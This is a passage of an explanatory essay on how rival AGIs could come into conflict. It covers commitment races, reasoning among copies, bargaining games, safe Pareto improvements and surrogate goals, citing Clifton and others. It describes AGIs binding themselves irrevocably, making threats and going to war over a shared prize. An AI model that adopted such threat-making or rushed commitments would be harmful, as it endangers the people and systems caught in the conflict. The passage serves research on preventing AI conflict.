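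Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theorists object that Ann's choice can't affect Ben's, so in the prisoner's dilemma she does better by leaving, whatever he does, even if he is her exact copy. Those who think an agent should choose for all its copies reply that agents who reason this way end up with 10, while causal reasoners end up with 7. Whoever is right, identical models may still choose differently, as the disagreement among AI investors showed. Rivals are also likely to have different information, weapons and goals.

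| Remedy | Cause of conflict it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | Inability to commit | Readable code, and proof that it is the code that will run |
| Conditional disclosure | Private information | Verifiable evidence, and a binding promise not to exploit it |
| Joint successor | Inability to commit | Time to build and check it, and agreement on the treaty |
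| Reasoning among copies | Miscoordination | Very similar reasoning and circumstances, and knowledge of this |

Time may be the scarcest of these requirements. An AGI that pauses to redesign itself so that others can inspect it might fall behind a rival that doesn't. Clifton thinks this is most likely soon after several AGIs emerge. Some limits on inspection might also be permanent. If an agent's willingness to fight depends on too many factors to summarize, a rival could discover it only by running computationally intensive simulations.

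### Commitments that collide

In Schelling's game, both sides prefer the same outcome, so they know what to aim for. When rivals have to divide something, there may be many peaceful outcomes, and they may disagree about which is best. Better tools for making commitments don't settle that disagreement.

Suppose two AGIs must divide a prize worth 10, and each commits to being firm or flexible before learning the other's choice. If both are flexible, each gets 5. If only one is firm, it gets 6 and the other gets 4. If both are firm, they go to war and get nothing.

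An agent does better by being firm if it thinks its rival has less than a 20% chance of being firm. If each puts that chance at 10%, each expects 5.4 from being firm and 4.9 from being flexible, so both commit to being firm and they go to war. Neither miscalculated, but their beliefs about each other were wrong. Accurate beliefs would help, but they would not necessarily prevent war. In one equilibrium, each agent is firm 20% of the time, so they fight 4% of the time.

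A greater ability to commit can make this worse. A firm agent that sees the clash could back down and take 4 instead of nothing, but not if it has bound itself irrevocably. An agent also gains by visibly committing first, because its rival's best response is then to accept 4. Each therefore has a reason to commit quickly, before it has thought carefully or found out what the other is doing. Writers on AI conflict call this the commitment races problem.

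Rivals that can read each other's code can still end up in conflict. A program that yields to programs that refuse to back down encourages rivals to submit that kind, and two programs that both refuse will still clash. Clifton also warns that more credible commitments could embolden agents to make more threats. Perfect commitment and disclosure might end the conflicts that arise from secrecy and broken promises, but partial improvements could increase the damage in the meantime.

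One proposal for limiting the harm is for agents to agree in advance that if their commitments clash, they will try a second round of bargaining, then a third, and so on. Clifton also mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of fairness. An agent that considers an equal split fair could accept a demand for 6 out of 10 with a probability just below five-sixths. The agent making the demand would then get slightly less than 5 on average, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than half. If it asked anyway, they would fight about one time in six instead of every time.

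Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer developed, change what happens after a clash. Suppose the two AGIs bargain through representatives and agree beforehand to replace any war with a less destructive contest that leaves each with 3 on average. If the representatives bargained with this in mind, being firm would be less risky and they would do it more often, so they must keep bargaining as if a clash still left them with nothing. Every other outcome then stays as likely as before, and both AGIs do better whenever the contest replaces a war. The AGIs don't need to know how likely a clash is to see that they benefit.

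A related idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Its designers would choose something harmless, such as simulating clouds, and make the AI respond to a threat to do it exactly as it would to a threat against something its owner values. A rival could then get the same leverage from the harmless threat, and carrying it out would do little damage.

These proposals have demanding requirements. The version of safe Pareto improvements that Clifton cites requires both sides to have strong abilities to commit and disclose, since each must verify that the other's representative will bargain as before. The two sides must also adopt the arrangement before either makes a commitment that rules it out. Clifton therefore suggests giving the people who oversee early AGIs guidance on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage, and which to prevent until the systems understand the risks better.
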